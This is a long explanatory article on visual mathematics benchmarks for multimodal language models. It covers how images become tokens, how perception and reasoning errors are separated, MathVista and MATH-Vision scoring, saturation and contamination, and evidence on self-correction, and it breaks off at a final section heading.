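# Visual mathematics benchmarks for multimodal language models: how they are built and what they show about perception and reasoning

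## What a visual maths problem asks of a model

A visual mathematics benchmark is a set of maths questions with pictures, such as geometry figures, function graphs, charts or photographed worksheets. Researchers use these benchmarks to test multimodal models, which are language models that accept images as well as text. Each item consists of a question, its picture and a reference answer. The tester gives the model the question and picture, then reports the share of items on which the model's answer matches the reference. The model has to get facts from the picture and then do mathematics with them. A wrong answer can come from misreading the picture, from faulty mathematics, or from a failure to connect the two.

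In one simple item, the figure is a triangle with corners A, B and C. A small square is drawn in the corner at B, the number 5 is written beside AB, and 13 is written beside AC. The question is "What is the length of BC?" The square marks a right angle, so AC is the longest side, and Pythagoras' theorem gives BC² = 13² − 5² = 144. The reference answer is therefore 12. The question contains no numbers, so nobody could solve the item from the text alone.

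### From pixels to an answer

A language model represents words or pieces of words, called tokens, as lists of numbers (vectors). A picture must also be converted into vectors before the model can use it. Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the usual design, which combines a vision encoder, a small connecting network and a language model.

Software first cuts the picture into a grid of square patches. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI counts one patch per 32 × 32 pixels, so a 1024 × 1024 picture of the triangle makes 1,024 patches. The vision encoder, a neural network already trained on many images, turns the patches into vectors, each of which also carries information about the surrounding patches. The connecting network then converts these vectors into the format that the language model takes as input. In Qwen3-VL, it also merges each 2 × 2 block of vectors into one visual token.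 *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that in the earlier Qwen 2.5 VL models, the vectors join the language model's context like any other token, and the model uses the figure and the question together as it writes.

The size of the patches limits how much detail this process preserves. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes models in which one visual token covers 48 × 48 pixels and a resizing rule keeps each picture within a maximum set between 70 and 1,120 tokens. With a maximum of 280, the square picture of the triangle shrinks to 768 pixels a side and yields 256 tokens. With a maximum of 1,120, it grows to 1,584 pixels a side and yields 1,089. If the "13" was 32 pixels high in the original, it is half a token high in the small version and a full token high in the large one.

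*Do You See Me* (Kanade and Ganu, 2026) varied the size of simple shapes and found that accuracy dropped sharply once a shape was about as small as an encoder patch. Shrinking images seems to have a modest effect on maths benchmarks. Gemma 4's largest model scored 85.6% on MATH-Vision, a collection of maths problems with pictures, with a limit of 1,120 image tokens, and 83.4% with a limit of 280. The same reduction lowered its score by nine points on questions about crowded infographics. Most maths figures are probably sparse enough to stay legible after some shrinking.

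Some recent models have no vision encoder. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 maps raw patches into the language model with a single matrix multiplication, and the language model does the remaining visual processing. For *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained matched models with and without an encoder. The encoder-free models needed more computation to reach the same quality on image data, but there was almost no gap on science and maths material, where the pictures are mostly text, symbols and simple diagrams.

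Once the model has the visual tokens, it can answer directly or first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. For the triangle, the chain might be: the right angle is at B, so AC is the hypotenuse and BC² = 169 − 25 = 144, which gives BC = 12. These steps matter a great deal in maths. In *See, Think, Use*, Ding, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, on 500 items from DynaMath, a benchmark that regenerates each problem with new values. The model got 39.8% right when it answered directly and 70.6% when it wrote five chains of thought and took a vote over their answers. Giving it at least four times as many visual tokens instead raised its accuracy only to 42.2%.

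### Perception, reasoning and integration

*What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (Chung, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives the three skills testable definitions. Each geometry problem starts from a list of facts S and an operation φ, and the answer is the result of applying φ to S. For the triangle, S contains AB = 5, AC = 13 and "AB is perpendicular to BC", and φ is "compute the length of BC".

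Perception means getting the facts in S out of the picture. A model fails at it if it reads the 13 as an 18, attaches the 13 to the wrong side, or overlooks the little square. Such errors are common. Chung and colleagues tested several open models of seven to nine billion parameters and found that further training helped them recognise parallel lines and points on one line, but length values and perpendicular marks, which the triangle item depends on, stayed hard. OpenAI warns users about small text, dashed versus solid lines, and precise positions. *Math Blind* stresses that diagrams, unlike photographs, are symbolic and wholly artificial. In the triangle, a square a few pixels wide determines which side is the longest. An early error can also spoil the later reasoning. *Hierarchical Process Reward Models are Symbolic Vision Learners* (2025) describes geometry solutions that failed because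 the model had misidentified a corner or an angle at the start.

Reasoning means deriving the answer from facts already available. Chung and colleagues test it alone by replacing the figure with a complete description in words. If a model is given a right triangle with a hypotenuse of 13 and a leg of 5, and calculates the other leg as BC = 13 − 5 = 8, it has made a reasoning error.

Integration means choosing the right facts from the picture and using them at the right step. Suppose a model correctly names B when asked where the right angle is, and also solves the problem when it is stated in words. Given the figure and the question together, it writes BC² = 13² + 5² and answers 13.9, treating the hypotenuse AC as one of the short sides. Chung and colleagues count an integration error when a model passes both separate tests but fails the full item. They concede that, because this category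 holds whatever failures the separate tests don't explain, it may include misreadings those tests missed.

Ding and colleagues measured something close to it on MathVerse, a benchmark of mostly geometry problems. Of the problems that Qwen3-VL-8B solved from its own written description of the figure, it solved 81.9% from the figure itself when it answered directly, and 92.4% with a chain of thought.

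### What the score counts

Most benchmarks report final-answer accuracy, the share of items where the model's final answer matches the reference, regardless of the steps. This measure is easy to compute and compare, but an answer gets full credit even if it depends little on the figure.

Multiple choice is the clearest case. If the triangle item offers 8, 12, 13.9 and 18, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time. A model that notices only the right angle and the 13 can rule out the two options longer than 13 and then guess correctly half the time. When Kanade and Ganu turned an open question about counting shapes into a multiple-choice one, the accuracy of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, rose from 23.19% to 41.80%. They conclude that the model exploited cues in the options, but guessing alone may explain the rise. If there were four options, a model that knew the answer 23.19% of the time and guessed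 otherwise would score about 42%.

A text shortcut is a way to reach the right answer from the wording alone, without using the picture. Suppose a question reads "In the right triangle ABC, AB = 5 and AC = 13. What is BC?" The figure only shows which angle is the right one, and a model trained on many textbook examples of the 5-12-13 triangle can answer 12 without looking at it. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) withheld the images from six general and medical benchmarks, and four leading models of 2025 kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. Text shortcuts seem to help less on maths items. Without the image, the two small models that Ding and colleagues tested got about 35% on multiple-choice MathVerse items and about 20% on DynaMath.

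### One score, many explanations

A little probability makes the difficulty exact. Let p be the chance that a model reads the figure correctly, r the chance that it solves the item once it has read the figure, and g the chance that it gives the right answer after a misreading, by luck, elimination or a text shortcut. Every item falls into one of two cases, read or misread, so

P(correct) = p·r + (1 − p)·g.

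Integration has no separate variable here, so a model that reads the figure and then misuses what it read has a lower r.

Two models with g = 0.2 can get the same score with different strengths. Model X reads well and reasons poorly (p = 0.9, r = 0.6), and it scores 0.54 + 0.02 = 56%. Model Y reads poorly and reasons well (p = 0.6, r = 0.8), and it scores 0.48 + 0.08 = 56%.

| | p | r | g | Score | Score if p were 1 | Score if r were 1 |
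|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 56% | 60% | 92% |
| Model Y | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 56% | 80% | 68% |

Perfect reading would raise Model X's score by 4 points and Model Y's by 24, but the two scores alone do not show which model needs a better encoder and which needs better mathematical reasoning. If g is 0.2, any p and r that satisfy p·(r − 0.2) = 0.36 give the same 56% score, from perfect reading (p = 1) with r = 0.56 to perfect reasoning (r = 1) with p = 0.45. In practice g is also unknown, so a score gives one equation with three unknowns.

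The problem does not depend on the choice of formula. Ding and colleagues assume that the weaker skill sets the limit, so they multiply the lower of the seeing and thinking scores by a factor for use. If use is perfect, both models score 60% under their rule.

A model's written steps can contain errors that its score doesn't reflect. About 4% of Model X's correct answers follow a misreading, compared with 14% of Model Y's. Kanade and Ganu checked the written solutions of Claude Sonnet 3.5, a 2024 model, to 150 IQ-style puzzles and found a perception error in 29% of its correct answers.

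A single benchmark score does not show whether perception or reasoning limits a model. Google DeepMind reports 46.0% on MATH-Vision for Gemma 3's 27-billion-parameter model and 85.6% for the slightly larger Gemma 4. The newer model wrote out its reasoning before answering and the older one did not, but the two also processed images differently, so the 40-point gain could come from better reasoning or better perception. The benchmark's name does not settle the question either, because the limiting skill can differ between models on the same benchmark. *Perception or Reasoning?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimated how many of a model's errors would be fixed by better visual information and how many by a stronger reasoner. On MME, a general image benchmark, the stronger reasoner fixed more errors for two Qwen models, while better visual information fixed far more for a Gemma model.

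### Where the formula is too simple

The formula treats reading a figure as one event that succeeds or fails, but an item usually depends on several facts. If a figure contains seven relevant facts and the model reads each correctly 95% of the time, independently, it reads the whole figure correctly only about 70% of the time. Some misreadings are harmless because the solution never uses the misread fact.

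A more serious fault is that p and r influence each other. Suppose the model reads the 13 as a 3. BC² then comes out as 9 − 25, and a model that notices this is impossible can go back and correct the reading. Chung and colleagues found signs of such corrections. Training on text alone improved several models' scores on questions that only asked what the figure showed. On questions that a model got right only after the training, it reconsidered more often in its written steps, and the researchers suggest that better reasoning had helped the models to revise a first reading.

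In Yang and colleagues' estimates, some of the errors that better perception would fix would also be fixed by better reasoning. A strong reasoner may be able to solve a problem from a vague description of the figure where a weak one needs a precise description. Improving either the description or the reasoning can then correct the answer, so an error can't always be assigned to a single cause.

The formula also assumes that the model looks once and then reasons. *Position* (2025) argues that current models work roughly this way, encoding the image once and then reasoning in text, which loses evidence that words cannot carry in geometry and counting tasks. Kanade and Ganu's results support a milder version of this claim. Chain of thought helped on tasks whose content, like the triangle's, is easy to put into words, and often hurt on tasks that need a view of the whole shape.

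But the visual tokens stay in the context, so a model can use them again at any step, and some systems also crop or enlarge part of the picture before they continue. Ding and colleagues had two models draw a box around the relevant region of a large photograph and then look at an enlarged crop of it. Qwen3-VL-8B's score rose from 82.7% to 88.5%, while the score of InternVL3.5-8B, whose boxes rarely landed on the target, fell from 69.6% to 67.0%. For such models, p depends partly on whether the reasoning leads the model back to the right part of the figure.

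## Problem collections scored by the final answer

Most visual maths benchmarks are large collections of items like the triangle problem, and two became standard. MathVista, from 2023, takes most of its items from older datasets, and MATH-Vision, from 2024, takes its problems from mathematics competitions. The best model of the time answered half of MathVista and a quarter of MATH-Vision correctly. The best models of 2026 get about 90% on MathVista and more than 95% on MATH-Vision. The meaning of that rise depends on where the items came from and how the testers scored them.

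### How a collection comes together

*MathVista* (Lu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) draws on 28 datasets published by other researchers to cover many kinds of pictures. Nine are maths datasets, with geometry problems, illustrated word problems and college textbook questions, and they supplied 2,666 items. The other 19 are general datasets about photographs, charts, documents and medical scans, and only some of their questions involve maths.

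To find those questions, a program selected every question that had a numerical answer or contained a quantity word such as "most", "total" or "half", which left 4,949 candidates. Three expert annotators then reviewed each candidate, and the benchmark kept those that a majority thought needed mathematical reasoning. The annotators agreed well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.775, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Capping each source at 400 questions left 2,739.

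MathVista's annotation instructions ruled out questions that only ask for counting or reading a number. This removed most items that test perception alone, so almost any error on the benchmark could come from either perception or reasoning. A few perception-only items remain, including one that shows a beaker and asks for the highest amount it measures.

Lu and colleagues added 736 items of their own in three sets, based on puzzle figures from IQ tests, graphs of functions, and figures from research papers. Three reviewers independently answered each of these questions and disagreed on only six. The check covered 12% of the collection, and the other items keep the answers from their original datasets.

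The team then split the collection into two parts. The smaller part, a sample of 1,000 items called testmini, has public answers and is meant for quick tests during development. The team withheld the answers to the other 5,141 items so that nobody could train a model on them, and promised an online platform to score submissions. The two parts are about equally hard. One early open model scored 26.1% on testmini and 25.4% on the larger part, and GPT-4 with written descriptions of the pictures scored 33.9% and 31.7%. Many developers report only the testmini score, as in *H-OPD* (2026), a paper on training multimodal models, and the model card for *Kimi K2.5*, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

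The model writes a full response, GPT-4 extracts the short answer from it, and a program converts that answer to a standard form, such as an option letter or an integer, and compares it with the reference. Lu and colleagues checked the GPT-4 step on 200 responses and found it correct more than 99.5% of the time. The comparison only works if every question has one short answer, so no item can ask for a proof. Of the items, 55.2% are multiple choice, with 3.4 options on average, and the rest ask for an integer, a decimal or a list of numbers.

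Cruder ways of extracting answers can distort the scores. *M3Kang* (Torres-Camps, Mitrani Hadida and colleagues, 2026) tested models on five-option problems from the Kangaroo school contest. Its program took the last option letter in each response and recorded no answer if it found none. Three small Gemma models scored between 15% and 19%, below the 20% expected from random guessing, because they didn't follow the requested format.

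### MathVista's first scores and its human baseline

Lu and colleagues tested Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, in September and October 2023. They also gave the plain GPT-4 the questions without the pictures, along with two worked examples. These are the testmini results:

| | All items | Geometry problems | Illustrated word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
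| GPT-4, text only | 29.2% | 44.7% | 8.6% |
| Bard | 34.8% | 47.1% | 29.6% |
| GPT-4V | 49.9% | 50.5% | 57.5% |
| People | 60.3% | 48.4% | 73.0% |

Overall, GPT-4 got little out of the text. It scored only three points higher than always giving the most common answer for each type of question, which scored 26.3%. Random choice scored 17.9%. But GPT-4 solved 44.7% of the geometry problems without seeing a figure, while people who could see the figures solved 48.4%. Some of these questions give all the measurements in the wording. One states that triangle ABC has its right angle at C, with AC = 8 and AB = 10, and asks for sin B, which is 8/10 and can be found without the drawing. The average over the whole set hides these text shortcuts because they are concentrated in the geometry problems.

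Human judges read Bard's explanations for 250 items and found that in 14.9% of cases the answer was correct but the explanation was partly or wholly wrong.

The human score came from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each testmini question went to five workers. A worker had 20 minutes for five test questions and two qualifying questions, just under three minutes each. Lu and colleagues accepted only people with a high school diploma and a long record of approved work, and excluded anyone who failed the qualifying questions, which needed only elementary arithmetic.

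This procedure selects workers for care and hardly at all for mathematical knowledge. About 31% of the items are at high school level and 11% at college level, and the workers' accuracy fell from 70.4% on elementary questions to 52.6% on college ones. Their overall accuracy of 60.3% therefore estimates how well a careful adult does in a few minutes, probably years after their last maths lesson. A model that scores higher may still be worse than a good student. Comparing people and models on each type of item is more informative. The workers scored more than 15 points higher than GPT-4V on word problems but two points lower in geometry.

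### Competition problems

Models soon passed that baseline. In *Measuring Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning with MATH-Vision Dataset*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024) cited this and the narrow range of subjects in older collections as reasons to build a new one. They took 3,040 problems from 19 mathematics competitions and sorted them into 16 subjects and five difficulty levels. Competition problems usually come with an official answer, so they need much less filtering and labelling than MathVista did.

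The model card of Qwen3.8-27B, from Alibaba's Qwen team, includes a problem that seems to come from MATH-Vision, judging by its file name. In it, four circles have their centres at the corners of a square, and the two big circles touch each other and both small ones. The task is to find how many times larger the big radius is than the small one.

Suppose the square has side a and the circles have radii R and r. The two large circles are centered at opposite corners and touch, so 2R equals the diagonal, a√2. Each side joins the centers of a large circle and a small one that touch, so R + r = a. Hence R = a/√2 and r = a − a/√2, and the ratio R/r is 1/(√2 − 1) = 1 + √2, or about 2.41. The wrong options include √5 (about 2.24), 2.5 and 0.8π (about 2.51), so a rough measurement of the drawing would not settle the question. But a solver could sketch the figure from the wording alone, so a strong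 reasoner may not need the picture.

The official leaderboard on the MATH-Vision website (*Measuring Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning*, 2024) has entries dating back to February 2024. GPT-4V scored 22.8%, or 24.0% with a chain of thought, compared with 7.2% for random guessing. People with at least a high school diploma scored 68.8% on testmini, a 304-item subset. GPT-4V's score was less than half of its MathVista score, although people found the new problems no harder. The models that did best on MathVista failed some questions from tests for elementary school pupils.

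The leaderboard also gives scores by subject for some models. One of them is Step R1-V-Mini, which scored 56.6% overall in April 2025:

| Subject | People | Step R1-V-Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Topology | 99.8% | 30.4% |
| Counting | 98.5% | 28.4% |
| Areas | 47.2% | 65.8% |
| Angles | 33.5% | 66.5% |

People were nearly perfect on problems that can be solved by looking carefully at the picture, and weak on those that require a theorem they may only half remember. The model showed the opposite pattern. This suggests that perception limited the model in counting and topology, but does not establish it, because problems from different subjects differ in many ways besides how much they depend on looking at the picture.

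### Schoolchildren as the comparison

Torres-Camps and colleagues had a better human baseline. Their M3Kang collection contains 1,747 problems from the Kangaroo contest, which more than six million pupils enter each year. They took the Catalan mathematical society's contest papers from 2007 to 2024 and translated them into English and 107 other languages. The society also supplied problem-by-problem results for more than 68,000 pupils aged 10 to 18 who took the 2024 contest, on problems the organisers had set for their grade.

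With these data the researchers could rank a model among the pupils. Kimi-Thinking-2506, an open model from 2025, would have done worst against the youngest pupils, ranking ahead of 47% of them at the lowest level. It would have ranked ahead of 58% and 74% at the next two levels, between 94% and 97% at the four levels above those, and 78% at the highest level.

Torres-Camps and colleagues found no significant correlation between the problems that pupils find hard and those that models find hard. Pupils did better on items with figures than on text-only items, while models did worse. After examining the problems by hand, the researchers suggest that lower-level problems mostly require understanding the picture, while higher-level problems give more of the information in the text, so a model can often reason to the answer without the figure. Grade levels therefore seem to be a poor guide to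 how hard an item is for a model, and the same may be true of MATH-Vision's five difficulty levels.

The best model in this test, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 76.4% of the English problems right. If it guessed at random among the five options whenever it could not solve a problem, the share x that it solved satisfies x + 0.2(1 − x) = 0.764, so x is about 70%.

### Where the scores stand in 2026

In early 2026, Moonshot AI reported that Kimi K2.5 scored 90.1% on MathVista's testmini and that four rival models scored between 80.2% and 89.8%. In June 2026, Kimi K2.5 still ranked first among the 23 models on LLM Stats' *MathVista-Mini*, which tracks published scores.

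MATH-Vision's official leaderboard stops in August 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro (73.3%) and GPT-5 (72.0%) lead it and are the only entries above the human score. Later figures come from the developers. LLM Stats' *MathVision* ranks Kimi K2.6 first with 93.2% but does not show whether the model could use tools, which matters a great deal. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), published in July, reports scores with and without tools for five models. With tools, a model could write and run Python code while it worked on the problem.

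| Model | Without tools | With Python |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 95.8% | 97.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 94.8% | 98.6% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 94.3% | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 92.2% | 96.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 86.7% | 97.1% |

In August, Qwen reported 90.0% without code and 94.6% with it for Qwen3.8-27B, a model with about a hundredth of Kimi K3's parameters. For the larger Qwen3.8-Max, the release notes in Tabbit's *qwen official release notes and complete performance results* list 95.2% and 97.7%, presumably without and with code.

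Small differences between such figures mean little, partly because scores reported for the same benchmark can come from different sets of items. *H-OPD*, for example, tests on the 304-item subset of MATH-Vision. The official leaderboard's heading lists all 3,040 items, but at least one entry probably comes from the subset too. All 16 subject scores of Skywork-R1V2-38B are multiples of 1/19, as they would be if the 304 items were divided equally among the 16 subjects, with 19 in each. For a model with a true accuracy of 95%, the margin of error (at 95% confidence) is about 0.8 points on the full set and 2.5 points on the subset.

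### How to read a saturated score

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer tells them apart. A standard model from educational testing, the Rasch model, helps to explain why this happens near the top of the scale. Stanford AIMS's *MathVista MINI*, a database of the answers that 263 tested systems gave to the testmini items, uses it. Each system has an ability θ and each item a difficulty z, and the chance of a correct answer is

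q = σ(θ − z), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The slope of this curve is q(1 − q). It is 0.25 on an item that a system gets right half the time and 0.0475 on an item that it gets right 95% of the time, so the same gain in ability raises the score only about a fifth as much on the easier item. Random error also shrinks near the top, but a benchmark of items at the 95% level still needs about five times as many items as one at the 50% level to detect a given gain.

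The Stanford database lists MathVista as not saturated, probably because many of the 263 systems are much weaker than the leaders and the benchmark can still rank the weaker ones.

A very high score narrows the possible chances of correct reading (p) and correct solving (r) more than a middling one does. Under the formula P(correct) = p·r + (1 − p)·g, a score of 56% was consistent with a wide range of values for both. With GPT-5.6 Sol's 95.8% and g = 0.2, both must be about 0.95 or higher, so the model reads and reasons well on these items.

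The argument depends on g being small. If the model could still use the wording to solve 80% of the items whose figures it misread, p could be as low as 0.79. The small models that Ding and colleagues tested without pictures did poorly, but models that reason better can probably solve more from the wording, as the circle problem suggests.

A model's training data may also contain the test items or close copies of them, a problem known as contamination. MathVista's hidden answers protect against it only partly, since 88% of the items come from datasets that were already public. MATH-Vision's problems come from contests that many people have taken, and other researchers reuse them. *Re-ranking Reasoning Context with Tree Search Makes Large Vision-Language Models Stronger* (2025) describes a system that looks up similar solved problems before it answers. Its library consisted of 2,736 MATH-Vision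 test items, and the test used the other 304. This is a legitimate experiment, but its score is not comparable with that of a model without access to the 2,736 items. Contests also reuse problems. Torres-Camps and colleagues had to remove duplicates from the Kangaroo papers, so a model trained on old papers may already have seen problems that appear in newer ones.

The surest protection is to use unpublished material. *MathSight* (2025), a university-level benchmark, takes its items from a company's private documents.

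It is hard to say how much contamination has raised scores on the public collections. Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 86.7% to 97.1% when it could run code. This suggests that memorization is not the main explanation for that model's scores, because a model that had memorized the answers would not need the code.

Wrong reference answers matter more as scores approach 100%. Qwen's staff checked MATH-Vision by hand, found a small number of errors, and computed their scores on a corrected version, so their figures are not strictly comparable with Moonshot AI's. On the full 3,040 items, Claude Fable 5's score of 98.6% would mean about 43 answers marked wrong. If 1% of the reference answers were wrong, they could account for about 30 of those 43.

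Guessing explains little of the rise in MathVista scores from GPT-4V's 49.9% to Kimi K2.5's 90.1%. If a model guesses whenever it cannot solve an item, and 17.9% of those guesses are right, then GPT-4V solved about 39% of the items and Kimi K2.5 about 88%. Multiple choice also helps in a way this correction misses, because a model that calculates 3.1 for the circle problem can see that no option matches and start again.

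Tools change what the score measures. With Python, Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 13.3% to 2.9%. Code can help perception by enlarging part of the figure, and it can take over some of the reasoning by doing the algebra. The final answer does not show which helped. Python also narrows the gap between models, from nine points across the five in Moonshot AI's table to less than two.

Moonshot AI ran the same five models on PerceptionBench, its in-house test of elementary visual skills, and they scored between 47.2% and 59.7%. These scores can't be compared directly with those on MATH-Vision, because each test's makers choose how hard it is. Still, models that solve nearly all of MATH-Vision make many errors on other pictures, probably because competition figures are clean and simple and the problem text often repeats what they show.

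## How hard the problems must be, and the case for self-correction

The best models now solve more than 90% of MATH-Vision, so a benchmark needs harder problems to separate them. One way to make a problem harder is to require a longer solution. Longer solutions also give testers a chance to observe self-correction, in which a solver notices and fixes its own mistake within the same solution.

The triangle item from the first section is too short to test self-correction. A solver sees the right angle, recalls Pythagoras' theorem and answers 12, so the item tests reading and recall. Once models do both reliably, their scores bunch near 100%, and they make too few mistakes to show whether they can correct them. This is the argument for items with enough steps that even a good solver often has to correct a mistake along the way.

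### What self-correction is worth

Suppose a model gets each step right 95% of the time, independently of the other steps, and one wrong step makes the final answer wrong. It then solves a 4-step problem with probability 0.95⁴, or 81%, and a 20-step problem with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%. Now suppose it also corrects half of its errors. Each step is then right with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.975, and the success rates rise to 90% and 60%. Correction adds 9 percentage points on the 4-step problem and 24 on the 20-step problem.

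| Steps | No repair | Half of errors repaired | Gain from repair | Half repaired, but figure misread 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 97.5% | 2.5 points | 78% |
| 4 | 81% | 90% | 9 points | 72% |
| 20 | 36% | 60% | 24 points | 48% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 8% | 7 points | 6% |

The last column assumes that each problem includes a figure, which the model misreads 20% of the time and never checks again. This lowers the score on 20-step problems from 60% to 48%. Even with perfect reasoning in the later steps, the model would score only 80%. If its reasoning stayed the same but it caught half of its misreadings, it would score 54%.

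Correction is easier to detect on long problems because the gap is wider. If one model repairs half its errors and an otherwise identical model repairs none, a test would need roughly 115 four-step problems, but only about 30 twenty-step problems, for the expected gap between them to exceed the margin of error.

Problems can also be too long. The gain from repair peaks at about 27 steps, where the model scores 25% without repair and 50% with it, and then shrinks because the model fails almost every problem either way. The best length depends on the model's accuracy per step. At 99% accuracy, repairing half of the errors adds only 2 points on 4-step problems, and the gain peaks near 140 steps. A benchmark that revealed self-correction in one generation of models may therefore be a poor test of it in the next.

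The calculation leaves out false alarms, in which the model "corrects" a step that was right. If it turns 2% of its correct steps into errors this way, each step comes out right 95.6% of the time, and the score on 20-step problems drops from 60% to 41%. At 2.6%, self-correction no longer improves the score, and above that it lowers it.

A high score on long problems doesn't prove that the model corrects itself either. A model that gets 97.5% of steps right the first time and never repairs an error also scores about 60% on 20-step problems. Long problems reward self-correction, but final-answer accuracy doesn't distinguish it from getting the steps right the first time, so researchers have to examine the solutions or plant errors in them.

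### Accuracy falls as steps are added

Qiao, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *WE-MATH*, used real problems to measure the effect of length. They collected about 6,500 school maths problems with pictures, and three experts labelled each one with the mathematical ideas it needs, from a list of 67. A problem that needs two ideas counts as a two-step problem, and no problem has more than three steps. A step may take several lines of work, so these step counts are not directly comparable to those in the calculation above.

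GPT-4o, the strongest model tested at the time, correctly answered 72.84% of one-step problems and 43.64% of three-step problems on a test set of 1,740 multiple-choice items. Its accuracy on two-step problems was about 58%, calculated from the published counts. If the steps were independent and each as hard as a one-step problem, it would have scored 53% on two-step problems and 39% on three-step problems. It did slightly better, perhaps because a model can make a mistake and still guess the right option.

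The experts then split each of the 525 two-step and three-step problems into sub-problems, one for each idea. Every sub-problem supplies the answers to the earlier ones, and the last is the original question with all the earlier results filled in. An error in one part therefore can't spread to the next. Comparing the parts with the whole gives four outcomes:

| Sub-problems | Whole problem | Name in We-Math | GPT-4o | LLaVA-1.6-7B |
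|---|---|---|---|---|
| All right | Right | Complete mastery | 185 | 11 |
| All right | Wrong | Inadequate generalization | 80 | 13 |
| Some wrong | Wrong | Insufficient knowledge | 164 | 411 |
| Some wrong | Right | Rote memorization | 96 | 90 |

GPT-4o solved every sub-problem in 265 problems but still failed 80 of those problems (30%) when asked to solve them whole. In these cases it had the knowledge but could not combine it. It may have made an early mistake and carried it forward, or it may not have found the right order of steps, which the sub-problems reveal. Written explanations of the ideas reduced the number of problems that models failed for lack of knowledge, but made no noticeable difference on problems where they could solve every sub-problem.

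The term "rote memorization" is stronger than the data support. LLaVA-1.6-7B, a small open model, solved 101 whole problems, 90 of them despite failing a part. Random guessing among four or five options would have produced at least as many correct answers. For GPT-4o, 93 of the 96 such cases no longer count as rote memorization under a looser rule that allows one failed part in a two-step problem. Qiao and colleagues introduced this rule because models' answers are unstable.

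A problem is no longer hard for models just because it takes three steps to solve. GPT-4o scores about 67% overall on the We-Math test set. *DeepVision-103K* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, February 2026) reported 85.11% on We-Math for a model with only 8 billion parameters.

### Finding an error in a given solution

A model must find its errors before it can correct them. *PRISM-Bench* (Qian, Wan and colleagues, 2025) tested error-finding alone, using 1,044 visual puzzles from an exercise book, such as paper folding and series of figures. OpenAI's o3 rewrote each printed solution as numbered steps, put an error into one randomly chosen step, and rewrote the later steps to follow from it. Annotators checked that the location of the first wrong step was clear. The tested model saw the puzzle and the altered solution, and had to identify that step.

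The best of the 21 models, Skywork-R1V3-38B, correctly identified the step containing the error 62.3% of the time. GPT-5 did so 52.6% of the time, and the weakest model 12.3%. When the error was in the final answer, models often blamed an earlier step that was correct. When the error was a visual cue overlooked early on, they tended to point to a later step, where the contradiction was easier to see. They could often tell that something was wrong but not where the error was.

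Qian and colleagues also had the models solve the puzzles themselves. GPT-5 did best, solving 37.7%. The rank correlation between solving puzzles and finding errors was 0.62 across the models, and the researchers conclude that the two tasks capture different abilities. This may be true, but the correlation is weak evidence. Most models solved between 20% and 29% of the puzzles, about what guessing among four options would give, so their ranking as solvers is largely noise and would not correlate strongly with any ability.

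The test is easier than self-correction in one respect, because the model knows the solution contains exactly one error and so cannot wrongly flag a correct solution. It is harder in another, because the model must find the error, whereas a solver who suspects a mistake can start again without knowing which line is wrong.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *MAMath-Bench*, planted errors in 203 solutions to mathematical problems and asked models to locate and classify them. Several systems found nearly all the repeated steps and wrong calculations. None found more than about a third of the redundant steps, and most found almost none of the cases where two steps had been swapped. Each kind of error except wrong calculations has only 30 examples, so the percentages are rough. The pattern is still plausible, because a wrong calculation is visible in its own line, while noticing a misplaced step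 requires tracking which results depend on which.

### Do models correct their own solutions?

Reports of self-correction in visual maths go back to 2023, when Lu and colleagues noticed it while testing GPT-4V for MathVista. In some of their examples, GPT-4V checked each candidate answer against the conditions in the question. In another, it calculated a negative length, rejected it as impossible and looked for a different approach. They also show a case where it was still wrong after several tries, and they found self-correction weaker on questions in Mandarin. They believed it improved GPT-4V's score, but they support this only with worked examples.

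Later researchers tried to produce the behaviour by reinforcement learning, which trains a model by having it attempt many problems and strengthening whatever earned a reward. Meng, Du and colleagues (2025), in *MM-EUREKA*, trained open models with 8 and 38 billion parameters in this way. The reward depended on the final answer and the format of the response, not on whether the model checked its work. Accuracy on the training problems and response length both rose steadily.

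They also describe "visual aha moments", which appear in a few sample solutions. In one, the model finishes a solution, writes "Upon closer inspection", goes back to the figure and arrives at the correct answer. The measurements do not show how common these moments were or how often they fixed an error, since responses can also grow longer when the model writes out its working in more detail.

*Aha Moment Revisited* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined whether self-correction goes with more accurate answers. It took five small models that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning, and used a GPT-4o model to flag every solution in which a small model went back on a step or checked a result. The paper reports that flagged answers were no more accurate, but its figures are mixed. For three of the five models, the best accuracy among flagged answers was 2 to 5 points above the best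 accuracy overall, and for the other two it was about 3 points below. Models may also reflect more on problems they find hard, which would hide a benefit. The results therefore show no consistent gain from self-correction, but they don't rule one out.

Their second experiment is more convincing. Each model wrote four or eight solutions to a problem, and the final answer was either the most common one or the one the model picked after judging its own solutions. Voting won in 19 of 20 comparisons, sometimes by a wide margin. With four solutions on MathVista, the smallest model scored 52.7% by voting and 39.2% by judging. If these models could recognise a correct solution, judging should have beaten voting.

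Wu and colleagues also had the models judge answers without the picture, and conclude that this worked better. But in their tables the picture helped in 9 of the 20 comparisons, hurt in 10 and made no difference in one. The picture therefore had no consistent effect, which is a poor result for models meant to check answers about it.

### Turning back to the picture

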